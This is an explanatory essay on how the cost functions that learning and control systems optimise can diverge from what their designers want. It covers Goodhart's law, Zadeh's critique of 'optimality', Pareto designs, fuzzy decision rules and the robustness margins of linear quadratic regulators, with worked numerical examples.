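# Choosing the cost function a learning system optimises

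## What is a cost function, and where can it part from what is wanted?

A cost function assigns a number to each possible behaviour of a system, low for good behaviour and high for bad. Engineers write one when they want a computer to search for a good design instead of working it out by hand. Spam filters, flight controllers and language models all come from such searches. The number is nearly always a stand-in for something else the makers want, so a system can achieve a low cost without doing what they want. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer, devoted an editorial to this concern in 1958, before there was a machine-learning industry.

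The number a cost function produces has different names in different fields. Statisticians tend to call it a loss, and people who study optimisation call it an objective. It matters little whether the aim is to make it small or large, since the engineer can flip the sign, as the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving scores, the score is called a reward and training aims to make it large. Domke's course notes, *Empirical Risk Minimization and Optimization*, describe a loss as how much it "hurts" to predict one thing when the truth is another.

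The builder of a learning system decides how much each mistake counts. Suppose a clinic wants to post a single waiting time on its door, and the last five patients waited 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 minutes. One common cost is squared error, the square of the difference between prediction and truth. A sign that reads 6 minutes has a total squared error of 182, and a sign that reads 3 minutes has 227, so 6 is the better prediction. If the clinic instead adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them, 6 scores 24 and 3 scores 17, so 3 is better. Squaring makes the one 18-minute wait dominate the sum. In general, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, which here is 6, as Holland and Tanabe (2023) set out in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*.

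The general problem fits on one line:

$$h^{*} \in \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,\ell(h; Z)\,]$$

*H* is the feasible set, which contains all the systems the builder could actually have. *Z* is a case the system will meet, and *ℓ(h; Z)* is the cost when system *h* meets it. 𝔼 is the average over all the cases that will turn up, weighted by how likely they are. "Arg min" picks the member of *H* with the smallest average cost, and this is the optimum, *h\**. It is optimal only for that cost function and that set of candidates, so changing either may make a different system optimal.

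Even averaging the cost is a choice. Holland and Tanabe collect cases in which few people would want the system with the lowest average cost, for example because it does badly for an under-represented group or fails in a rare catastrophe that barely changes the average.

For a neural network, *H* contains every possible setting of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There are too many settings to try them all, so training searches for one with a low cost. In gradient descent, the standard method, the computer works out how the cost would change if each parameter moved a little, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. The formula averages over future cases, which the builder does not have, so the builder averages over past examples, the training data, and hopes that the future resembles them.

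### From the outcome to the system that training finds

Any project to train a learning system has an intended outcome, which is what people want from the system, whether or not anyone can measure it. They judge the finished system by a performance measure, but the search that produces it minimises a training loss. The result is whichever system the search happens to find. *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, a section of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, explains that the builder cares about a performance measure but reduces a different cost function, in the hope that the measure will improve too. Both the performance measure and the training loss are proxies, quantities that people optimise in place of the intended outcome.

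*Optimizing things*, a 2014 blog post on building recommender systems, traces the steps from a film recommendation company's aim to the cost function its engineers use. The company's aim is shareholder value. Its managers track the number of daily users and the share who come back on the second day. Its engineers train models on squared error, the squared gap between the stars a viewer gave a film and the stars the model predicted. In one hypothetical case, a new model has a lower squared error than the old one, but the user figures fall after its release, so the cost function has failed to track the managers' measures. In another, second-day returns rise while second-month returns fall, so the managers' measures may not track shareholder value.

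When second-day returns rise but the business does worse, the performance measure has omitted or distorted the intended outcome. Better training cannot fix this, because even a system with a perfect score would be optimising the wrong thing.

When squared error falls and the user figures fall too, the training loss no longer tracks the performance measure. Builders often accept this gap for a reason Grosse explains in *Training a Classifier*. The natural measure for a system that sorts cases into two classes is the number it gets wrong. But a tiny change to one parameter almost never changes the class of any case, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. Gradient descent then has no direction to move in. Grosse's remedy is a surrogate loss, a smooth cost that does change with every small change to a parameter.

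The remaining gap is between the training loss and the system that training finds. Training may not reach the minimum, and the system with the lowest loss on the training data may not have the lowest loss in use. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*, split this shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the best system in the feasible set may be worse than the best conceivable system. Estimation error comes from minimising the average loss over a sample when the goal is to minimise it over all cases. Optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it is finished. A larger feasible set reduces approximation error but raises estimation error, because it gives training more ways to fit accidents of the sample. More data reduces estimation error.

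*Optimization and Deep Learning* uses two curves to show how sampling can shift the minimum of a cost function. The true cost of setting a single parameter to *x* is *x* cos(π*x*), which has its minimum near *x* = 1.1. The cost on the training data is the same curve with a small ripple added, and its minimum is near 1.0. A search that finds the exact minimum of the training cost therefore misses the minimum of the true cost, and stopping the search early can give a better result. A search that starts at 1.2 and moves downhill on the training curve passes 1.1 on its way to the minimum. If the engineer stops it at 1.1, the true cost is about −1.05, compared with a true cost of −1.02 at the training minimum.

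Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that trained systems almost surely never satisfy their own objective, because approximation, estimation and optimisation error are all above zero in practice. Optimisation error can be negative, as the halted search shows, although they treat all three as non-negative. Their broader conclusion still holds, since the total shortfall cannot be negative and is almost never zero, but the shortfall can be too small to matter. Bottou and Bousquet use the same decomposition to argue that there is little point in minimising the training cost very accurately, because it is already an approximation. When computing time is the limiting factor, a crude method that processes more examples can beat a precise one that processes fewer.

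Shortfalls become serious when the cases a system handles in use differ in kind from its training data. Maier and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background, because it had learned to associate insects partly with foliage. A deployed system can also change the cases it handles. Recommendations alter what viewers watch, so last year's viewing records no longer describe their behaviour.

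### A fraud filter

Two reasonable measures can give very different results, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a bank has 1,000 card transactions, 10 of them fraudulent, and is choosing between two filters. Filter A flags nothing. Filter B flags 8 of the frauds and 30 legitimate transactions. Each missed fraud costs the bank 500 and each false alarm costs it 5.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
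| Frauds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 96.8% |
| Cost to the bank | 5,000 | 1,150 |

A ranks first on accuracy, although it is no filter at all, while B ranks first on cost by a wide margin. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so B's 30 false alarms outweigh the 8 frauds it catches. B is cheaper whenever a missed fraud costs more than 3.75 (30/8) times as much as a false alarm, and for this bank it costs 100 times as much.

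The set of filters available to the bank matters here as much as its cost function. If one of them caught all 10 frauds and raised no false alarms, it would be the best choice whether the bank measured accuracy or money. Two cost functions can both rank a perfect system first and still rank the imperfect systems available in opposite orders.

Holland and Tanabe note that when one class is very rare, even the lowest possible error rate can go with very poor results on that class. The balanced error partly fixes this by averaging the error rate among frauds and the error rate among honest transactions. Filter A scores 50%, because it misses every fraud and flags no honest transactions. Filter B scores about 11.5%, because it misses 20% of frauds and flags 3% of honest transactions. The balanced error doesn't include prices, but it ranks the two filters in the same order as their monetary cost.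 This is because honest transactions outnumber frauds by 99 to 1, so each missed fraud adds 99 times as much to the balanced error as each false alarm, and a missed fraud happens to cost the bank 100 times as much as a false alarm. With 100 frauds in 1,000 transactions, the weight would drop to 9, and the balanced error would match the monetary cost less closely.

The money figure is itself a proxy. If a shopper whose card fails at the till moves to another bank, the false alarm costs the bank more than 5, and the bank may never find out which customers left for that reason.

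### Why builders use proxies at all

Optimising the intended outcome directly is sometimes possible, but more often something prevents it. Some outcomes cannot be measured, such as whether a viewer is glad to have spent the evening on a film. Others become known late. A bank, for example, may learn of a fraud only weeks afterwards, when the customer reads a statement. Some are too expensive to observe often because each check needs an expert or a trial on real users. Others are known but provide no useful gradient for gradient descent.

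*Optimizing things* describes the obstacles to optimising shareholder value directly. Shareholder value depends on all kinds of outside events, and a company cannot rerun the same year with a different model to see what would have changed. There is also no way to compute a gradient from shareholder value. The post then lists what a good substitute needs: a high correlation with the real goal, outcomes that the company can compare separately in a test, speed, and little noise. The training loss is easily the best substitute by every criterion except correlation, where it is the weakest.

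In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two groups of users and compares the results. By the post's figures, such a test takes about two weeks and yields roughly one bit of information, which is which version won. Running these tests one after another gives 26 answers a year. A team that only retrains a model and measures its squared error can try far more variants in the same time. A blind test, in which people compare the outputs of two algorithms side by side without knowing which is which, falls between the two. The testers are not the real users, so the result is biased, but it comes quickly and includes the testers' comments. The post's advice, which its writer says he learned "the hard way", is that a more biased measure is often worth using if it gives more answers sooner.

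A biased measure can still sort good models from poor ones as long as the bias is small compared with the differences between them. The bias starts to determine which model is chosen when the candidates are close, or when the search has found candidates that score well because of the bias.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from economics. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so many set targets for the quantity of money instead. Each country picked the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be a repost of the economist Charles Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, acknowledges that the oil shock and the upheavals of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway.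 But he was struck that the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, stated this as a law at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The entry describes the original as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The law therefore deserves only limited authority, and it describes a tendency without specifying how fast or how far a relation collapses, or whether it must.

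Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates the mechanism with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later. But a government that rationed rings to slow population growth would fail, since couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation is real, though it depends on habits that the policy gives people a reason to change. Filter A failed even though no fraudster adapted to it, because accuracy was a poor guide to the bank's losses from the first day. People now use the term "Goodhart's law" for both kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply it to overoptimisation in general, where people optimise a metric so far that optimising it further is useless or harmful. When that point arrives depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

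In at least one setting the collapse can be avoided. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who publishes a scoring formula fitted to honest data, and people who then alter their own data to score higher. They alter it until any further change would cost them more than it gains, and they alter an item more when the formula gives it more weight. In the simplest version, where the cost of an alteration grows with its square, each score rises by the square of the weight, divided by a number that represents how costly alteration is. With a weight of 2 and a cost number of 4, everyone's score rises by 1. A statistician who knows the cost number can subtract 1 from every score in advance, which makes the predictions as good as they were on the honest data. People still pay to alter their data, although the subtraction cancels what they gain.

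## What did Zadeh object to in mathematical optimisation?

Zadeh's objections grew out of work on filters. In electrical engineering, a filter takes in a signal mixed with noise and estimates the signal alone. No filter separates the two perfectly, so engineers needed a way to decide which filter was best. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave them one in 1942. By 1958 Zadeh thought his colleagues had become too fond of the word "optimal".

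### Wiener's filter

Wiener set out his theory in a classified memorandum that circulated in 300 copies, as the historian Rudolf Seising recounts in Systems, Man & Cybernetics (2015). The theory deals with linear filters, whose output is a weighted sum of everything received so far:

$$\hat{s}(t+\alpha) = \int_0^\infty h(\tau)\,y(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here *y* is the received signal, which is the message *s* plus noise, and *h(τ)* is the weight on the signal received a time *τ* earlier. The output *ŝ* is the filter's estimate of the message. *α* is how far ahead the filter has to predict, and it is zero if the engineer only wants to remove noise. Wiener's filter uses the *h* that minimises the average squared error between *s* and *ŝ*.

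Squared error made this problem solvable. When an engineer multiplies out the square, the only averages left are averages of two values multiplied together, such as the received signal now times the received signal a second ago. Engineers call these averages correlations. The slope of a squared quantity is a linear function, so setting the slope to zero gives a linear equation for *h*, the Wiener–Hopf equation:

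$$R_{sy}(\tau+\alpha) = \int_0^\infty h(\sigma)\,R_{yy}(\tau-\sigma)\,d\sigma, \qquad \tau \ge 0$$

*R_yy* is the correlation of the received signal with itself at different times, and *R_sy* is the correlation of the message with the received signal. If Wiener had minimised the average size of the error without squaring it, he would not have had this equation, and in general would have needed to know much more about the noise than its correlations. Squared error is convenient, but that doesn't show that it measures what a user cares about, and in weather forecasting it favours blurred forecasts.

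The engineer also has to know the correlations. Wiener conceded that this information "will, in fact, never be complete", because nobody has records that run back for ever. He thought it a fair simplification to assume that the records reach much further into the past than the prediction reaches into the future. The theory also assumes that the statistics stay the same over time.

A filter with no memory shows how much depends on those statistics. Suppose it multiplies its input by a number *k*, called the gain. If the message has an average squared size of 9, the noise has an average squared size of 1, and the two are unrelated, the average squared error is 9(1 − *k*)² + *k*². The best gain is 0.9, which gives an error of 0.9. Now suppose the noise in the field has an average squared size of 9. A gain of 0.9 is still optimal for the noise the designer assumed, but the error is now 7.38,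 while a gain of 0.5 would have given 4.5.

In 1949 Zadeh wrote an extension of this theory, which he published with his doctoral supervisor, John Ragazzini. They allowed part of the signal to follow a smooth curve (a polynomial) instead of varying at random, and they gave the filter a limited memory, where Wiener had assumed an infinite one. They found the filter by solving a modified Wiener–Hopf equation.

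### The 1958 editorial

Zadeh (1958) set out his doubts in *What is optimal?*, a one-page editorial in the March issue of *IRE Transactions on Information Theory*. Seising quotes part of it and paraphrases the rest in Systems, Man & Cybernetics. According to that paraphrase, Zadeh described the search for an optimal system as three steps. The engineer chooses a performance criterion, specifies a class of acceptable systems by setting conditions on their design, cost and so on, and then accepts whichever system in the class does best by the criterion. For Wiener's filter, the criterion is squared error, the class is the linear filters, and solving the Wiener–Hopf equation gives the best filter in that class.

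Zadeh doubted that this recipe was any more sensible than the "relatively unsophisticated approach of the pre-Wiener era". He objected to the steps before the last one, where the engineer relies on judgement and a poor choice can spoil everything that follows, though he did not claim that the mathematics of the last step was wrong. The earlier steps have not become automatic since. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a 2024 textbook, still has its readers work out what the alternatives are, how to measure each criterion and how uncertain the measurements are.

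Zadeh accused engineers of making "a fetish of optimality" and of placing too much confidence in a system that is "in effect, optimal by definition". Almost any design is optimal for some criterion and some set of assumptions, so calling a design optimal doesn't show that it is good until the engineer has defended both. In the gain example, a gain of 0.3 is a poor choice when the noise has an average squared size of 1, but exactly optimal when that average is 21. The statistician Peter Huber makes a similar observation about Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' formula gives the "best" procedure by definition once the analyst has fixed a model, including its prior probabilities.

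Zadeh also objected that choosing one criterion leaves out all the others that affect performance. A scalar criterion, which gives each system a single number, oversimplifies the problem. He thought a vector criterion, which gives each system a list of numbers, might suit the problem better but would be harder to handle.

Zadeh had already seen that even a simple task could have many possible criteria. In a 1952 paper he described a receiver that compares an incoming signal with every signal the sender might have sent and picks the nearest. Seising (2005), in his lecture slides *1965*, reproduces the paper's list of four ways to measure "nearest", including the largest gap, the average gap and the square root of the average squared gap. Suppose the incoming signal differs from one candidate by 2 at each of four moments, and from another by 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average gap is 2 for the steady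 candidate and 1.25 for the uneven one, so the receiver picks the uneven one. If it uses the square root of the average squared gap, the distances are 2 and 2.5, so it picks the steady one and reads the same transmission as a different message. Zadeh added that in many practical situations it is inconvenient or even impossible to define such a distance.

Using several criteria does not settle the matter by itself. Seising illustrates the editorial with three designs and three criteria:

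| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
| B | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 1 |
| C | Design 3 | Design 1 | Design 2 |

An engineer might compare the designs in pairs and prefer whichever is better on more criteria. Design 1 beats design 2 on two of the three criteria, design 2 beats design 3 on two, and design 3 beats design 1 on two. Each design therefore loses to another, a pattern voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. To choose one, the engineer has to decide how much each criterion matters or how large each difference is.

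### When nobody knows the probabilities

Zadeh's last complaint in the editorial was about how an engineer should decide when nobody knows how likely each case is. He rejected the usual answers from probability theory and game theory, writing that "no completely satisfactory rule for selecting decision functions is available" and that one was unlikely to appear soon.

In the gain example, the available rules give different answers. Suppose the noise has an average squared size of either 1 or 9, and the engineer has no idea which. A cautious engineer minimises the error in the worst case. Another treats the two cases as equally likely and minimises the average error. A third minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse the chosen gain performs than the best gain for the noise that actually occurs.

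| Rule | Gain | Error if noise is 1 | Error if noise is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case error | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| Smallest average error | 0.64 | 1.56 | 4.87 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.67 | 1.43 | 5.03 |

Each gain is optimal by its own rule, but the data cannot determine which rule to use because they contain no information about how often each kind of noise occurs.

Zadeh hoped that a rule might at least "delimit a set of 'good' designs", even if "in a somewhat equivocal manner", rather than pick a single best one. In the gain example, that set is the gains from 0.5 to 0.9. For any gain outside this range, some other gain does better whether the noise is weak or strong, so the engineer can discard it without knowing the probabilities. Within the range, a higher gain helps if the noise is weak and hurts if it is strong. Statisticians had already taken a similar step.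 Huber recounts that the decision theory founded by Abraham Wald shifted attention to procedures that perform best in the worst case and to admissible procedures. Any procedure that beats an admissible one in some cases does worse in others.

### Non-inferior designs

Five years later, in *Optimality and non-scalar-valued performance criteria*, Zadeh (1963) precisely defined the set of good designs for problems with several criteria. According to Seising's slides, Zadeh compares all systems with any given system and sorts them into those superior to it, those inferior or equal to it, and those not comparable with it. A system is non-inferior if nothing in the feasible set is superior to it, and optimal if everything in the feasible set is inferior or equal to it.

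Calling a system optimal is a much stronger claim than calling it non-inferior. With a scalar criterion, every pair of systems is comparable, so the same systems meet both definitions. With several criteria, there may be many non-inferior systems and no optimal one. The engineer Bart Kosko, in *Remembering Lotfi Zadeh* (IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine, 2018), describes the move to several criteria as replacing a total order, in which any two systems can be ranked, with a partial order, in which some pairs cannot. He credits Zadeh's note with starting a line of work on optimising several objectives at once. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had applied the same idea to people's welfare decades earlier, which is why many authors call non-inferior designs Pareto-optimal. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, still cites Zadeh for the term "noninferiority" in its documentation.

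The table illustrates the definition with five filters. Each filter has an error score and a delay score, and lower is better for both. The last three columns add the two scores with different weights.

| Design | Error | Delay | 20% error, 80% delay | 50% error, 50% delay | 80% error, 20% delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | **3.4** |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4.0** | 4.0 |
| C | 9 | 2 | **3.4** | 5.5 | 7.6 |
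| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| E | 3 | 8 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

B beats D on both scores, so the engineer can discard D without deciding how much delay matters. None of the other four beats another on both scores, so all four are non-inferior. Of these, C has the lowest weighted sum when error gets less than about 29% of the weight, A when it gets more than about 71%, and B in between.

No weighting puts E first, because E beats A only if error has less than half the weight and beats B only if error has more than 80%. Yet an engineer could have a good reason to want E. If the error must not exceed 3, only A and E qualify, and E has the shorter delay.

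E loses because it lies in a dent in the set of available designs. If the engineer could blend A and B half and half, so that their scores averaged out, the blend would have an error of 3 and a delay of 6.5, which is better than E. When the engineer can blend any designs this way, the feasible set is convex, meaning it has no dents. Zadeh worked out the case of a convex set in which each criterion is a weighted sum of the system's adjustable settings. He could then pass a flat surface through each non-inferior point, with the feasible set on one side and the superior systems on the other. The tilt of that surface corresponds to a set of weights. Reid and Citron (1971) studied the link between weights and non-inferior designs in more detail in *On noninferior performance index vectors*, especially for problems with two criteria.

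These results weaken the case for weighted sums, but they do not rule out every scalar cost. For example, the engineer could divide the error by 3 and the delay by 8 and minimise whichever result is larger. E then scores 1, A scores 1.125 and the others score more, so the engineer would choose E. Whenever someone can rank a finite list of designs from best to worst, some scalar cost will reproduce that ranking. But an engineer who has never had to trade delay against error may not have a ranking before seeing the designs, and a weight chosen in advance would then be a guess. Anyone who trains a system by gradient descent has to make that guess, or train several systems with different weights and compare them, because each training run reduces a single number.

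### Do fuzzy goals remove the choice?

A limit such as "error at most 3" treats a design with an error of 3.01 as a complete failure. Zadeh had once accepted such limits. *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages* (Seising, 2011) describes a 1950 article in which he imagined a computer replacing the admissions office at Columbia University. The machine would accept an applicant whose chance of earning a degree was above 60%, and reject one whose chance of failing the first year was above 20%. These rules conflict for an applicant with a 65% chance of a degree and a 25% chance of failing the first year, because the machine would have to both accept and reject the same person.

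In 1962 Zadeh wrote that the criteria for judging man-made systems are usually "far from being precisely specified". In 1965 he published his answer, the fuzzy set. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, but a fuzzy set has a membership function that gives each thing a grade of membership between 0 and 1. An error of 3.01 can then belong to the set of acceptable errors almost as fully as an error of 3.

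Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, applied this idea to choosing between alternatives. Richard Bellman was a mathematician known for dynamic programming, a method of solving a decision problem stage by stage. One of their examples of a fuzzy constraint is that a cost "should not be substantially higher than" some stated figure. Their basic rule gives each alternative *x* a grade *μ_G(x)* for how well it meets the goal and a grade *μ_C(x)* for how well it meets the constraint. Its overall grade is the lower of the two:

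$$\mu_D(x) = \min\{\mu_G(x),\ \mu_C(x)\}$$

The decision-maker then picks the alternative with the highest overall grade. Goals and constraints get equal treatment, and a high grade on one cannot make up for a low grade on the other.

To apply the rule to the five filters, suppose the grade for delay falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of 2 to 0 at a score of 10. A lenient engineer grades error the same way, while a strict engineer's grade for error reaches 0 at a score of 4.

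| Design | Delay grade | Lenient error grade | Lenient overall | Strict error grade | Strict overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.5 | **0.25** |

The lenient engineer chooses B and the strict engineer chooses E. The filters are the same, so the engineers disagree only because they use different membership functions for error. Each engineer also has to assume that a grade of 0.5 for error is just as good as a grade of 0.5 for delay, which acts much like a weight. Bellman and Zadeh therefore moved the choice of criterion into the membership functions, where the engineer still has to make it.

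Their method still has advantages. It lets people state a requirement as loosely as they actually hold it, and it can choose E, which no weighted sum can do. For the strict engineer, E's overall grade of 0.25 is also a sign that no available design meets both goals well. But the rule overlooks some improvements. A new filter with the same error as B and a delay of 3 would be better than B, but the lenient engineer would give both an overall grade of 0.75, because the overall grade cannot be higher than the error grade, which is 0.75 for both.

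### Wiener's own warning

Wiener, whose filter had started the fashion, soon gave his own warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), about machines that act too fast for people to correct them. If a bottle factory is programmed to maximise output, he wrote, the owner may be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He argued that when people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

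Part of his evidence came from a program that played checkers (draughts) at IBM. The simplest checkers programs gave fixed weights to quantities such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and played the move with the highest total. Wiener noted in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc*, that a programmer might combine such quantities "in a somewhat arbitrary manner", and that the chosen move is not usually the optimum. The IBM program learned its weights, stopping from time to time to work out which ones best matched the games that players had won. After some hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it, but it remained clumsy in the endgame, which calls for different weights, because it used the same ones at every stage.

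In checkers, a record of finished games shows which weights lead to wins. Wiener pointed out that nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on such a record, because fighting enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The programmers would have to use a war game instead. If its rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

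Wiener and Zadeh both worried about a criterion that leaves out something important. In the bottle factory, the missing quantity is sales. A designer who followed Zadeh's advice and scored output and unsold stock separately would have seen the problem on paper. But Zadeh was writing about how much an engineer can conclude from the word "optimal", so his complaint applies equally to a slow machine or one whose faults only waste money. The danger in Wiener's examples comes from speed and irreversible actions. A list of non-inferior designs helps people choose a design, but gives them no way to stop the machine afterwards.

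### Why engineers still compute optima

Even engineers who accept everything Zadeh wrote have good reasons to keep computing optimal designs, because an optimum is a benchmark. In the first gain example, the smallest possible error was 0.9, while a plain wire, which passes the input through unchanged, has an error of 1. An engineer who knows both figures knows that the best gain improves on the wire by only 10%, and may decide that it is not worth building. If the customer needs an error of 0.5, the engineer knows that no gain will achieve it and can look instead for a better sensor or a different type of filter. Channel capacity, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is a similar benchmark. It is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages with as few errors as the sender likes, and engineers judge practical codes by how close they come to it.

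Such a benchmark holds only for the class of systems and the statistics assumed in the calculation. A filter with memory may beat the best filter without it, and the limit of 0.9 is of little use if the noise is stronger than the engineer thought.

Optimisation can also help an engineer find the set of good designs that Zadeh wanted. The engineer can minimise a weighted sum several times with different weights to find A, B and C, and minimise delay under a series of limits on error to find E as well. A person can then compare the actual trade-offs among the four and choose. Zadeh himself never gave up optimisation, since the method he devised with Bellman ends by maximising a grade.

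Schoemaker (1991), in *The quest for optimality*, considers optimality more broadly, as a principle scientists use to explain both the path of light and the survival of the fittest, and examines its strengths and weaknesses. The engineer's case for optimality is narrower and easier to check, because an engineer can build the optimal design and measure qualities that the cost function left out. One such quality is how far a controller's behaviour can drift from the designer's model before the system becomes unstable. Rudolf Kalman and John Doyle found that only some optimal designs guarantee a margin for this drift.

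## Can a design be optimal and still be a bad one?

Optimal control is a fair test of Zadeh's complaint because engineers can solve its central problem exactly. It deals with feedback, in which a controller measures what a system is doing and adjusts its input in response, as a thermostat does. In the simplest version of the problem, every optimal controller has a safety margin, even though the cost function doesn't include one. A realistic change to the problem can remove almost all of that margin, leaving a controller that still minimises the cost function but is useless on a real machine.

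### The linear quadratic problem

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so that any excess temperature grows by itself. Let *x* be the number of degrees above target, and *u* the rate at which the equipment heats the reactor, or cools it when *u* is negative. The temperature follows

$$x' = a x + u$$

where *x'* is the change in *x* per minute and *a*, a positive number, is how fast the excess feeds on itself. The engineer wants to keep *x* near zero without much heating or cooling, and writes the cost as

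$$J = \int_0^\infty (q x^2 + u^2)\,dt$$

The weight *q* sets how much a temperature error matters compared with control effort. Engineers call this the linear quadratic problem because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic. For this reactor, the solution, called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), is *u* = −*kx*, which means cooling in proportion to the excess, with *k* as the gain.

Under that rule *x'* = (*a* − *k*)*x*, so the temperature returns to target only if *k* is greater than *a*. An excess of one degree then shrinks as *e*^−(*k*−*a*)*t*, and adding up the cost over time gives

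$$J(k) = \frac{q + k^2}{2(k-a)}$$

Setting the slope of *J* to zero gives *k*² − 2*ak* − *q* = 0, which rearranges to

$$q = k(k - 2a)$$

An engineer normally chooses *q* and solves for *k*. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, instead asked which costs make a given controller optimal. For the reactor, the last equation gives the answer. A gain below 2*a* cannot be optimal, because it would require a negative *q*, which would reward temperature errors. With *a* = 1, a gain of 3 is optimal for *q* = 3 and a gain of 5 for *q* = 15.

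| Gain | Cost if *q* = 3 | Cost if *q* = 15 | Time to halve an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 17.25 | 83 seconds |
| 3 | **3.00** | 6.00 | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 3.50 | **5.00** | 10 seconds |

The gain of 5 removes an error twice as fast but initially cools two-thirds harder. Both controllers are optimal, so the engineer can't use optimality to choose between them. The choice depends on *q*, which the reactor's chemistry doesn't determine.

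Even so, Kalman's result only partly supports Zadeh's remark that a system may be "optimal by definition". Any gain above 1 brings the temperature back to target, but no permitted *q* makes a gain of 1.5 optimal. Kalman extended this test to larger linear systems with one control input. If *L*(*iω*) is the gain of a signal of frequency *ω* after one trip round the feedback loop, then a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when |1 + *L*(*iω*)| is at least 1 at every frequency. For the reactor,

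$$|1 + L(i\omega)|^2 = \frac{\omega^2 + (k-a)^2}{\omega^2 + a^2}$$

which is at least 1 whenever *k* is at least 2*a*, as before. In practical terms, an optimal controller never makes a disturbance at the input worse than it would be without feedback.

The test no longer rules out bad designs if the engineer may choose from a wider family of costs. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed the cost to include a product of state and control, and showed that every linear system with a fixed feedback rule like the reactor's is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For example, the rule *u* = −0.5*x* is too weak to stop the reactor's temperature from running away, but its cost is exactly zero if we use the integral of (*u* + 0.5*x*)². That integral measures only how closely the controller follows the rule, so Zadeh's phrase is literally true here.

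### A safety margin that nobody asked for

Real equipment differs from the model. For example, a worn pump might deliver only a fraction *m* of the cooling that the controller commands. The temperature then follows *x'* = (*a* − *mk*)*x*, and it still returns to target if *m* is greater than *a*/*k*. Since every optimal gain *k* is at least 2*a*, the system stays stable whenever the cooling is more than half its intended strength, with no upper limit. Engineers call this range the gain margin.

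A delay in the cooling is a different kind of fault. The reactor stays stable as long as the delay is shorter than arccos(*a*/*k*)/√(*k*² − *a*²) minutes.

| Gain (*a* = 1) | Optimal for | Cooling can fall to just above | Delay must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no permitted *q* | 67% | 45 seconds |
| 2 | *q* = 0 | 50% | 36 seconds |
| 3 | *q* = 3 | 33% | 26 seconds |
| 5 | *q* = 15 | 20% | 17 seconds |

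The gain of 2 is a borderline case. When *q* = 0, the cost includes only effort, so the policy that minimises the cost is to do nothing and let the reactor overheat. A gain of 2 is the policy that brings the temperature back with the least effort.

The cost doesn't account for weak pumps or delays, but all the optimal gains tolerate a good deal of both. In a 1975 master's thesis at MIT, P. K. Wong proved that the gain margin also holds for systems with several inputs, even when all their strengths change at once (recounted in Safonov and Fan, 1997, *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*). Safonov and Athans (1977) extended the result to errors in timing in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*. The guaranteed phase margin is 60 degrees, so the loop tolerates a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace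 both margins to Kalman's inequality.

A sixth of a cycle is less time for a controller that reacts faster, so the tolerated delay in the table falls as the gain rises. An engineer would prefer the gain of 5 if worried about a worn pump, and the gain of 2 if worried about a slow thermometer. The gain of 1.5, which is not optimal, tolerates the longest delay.

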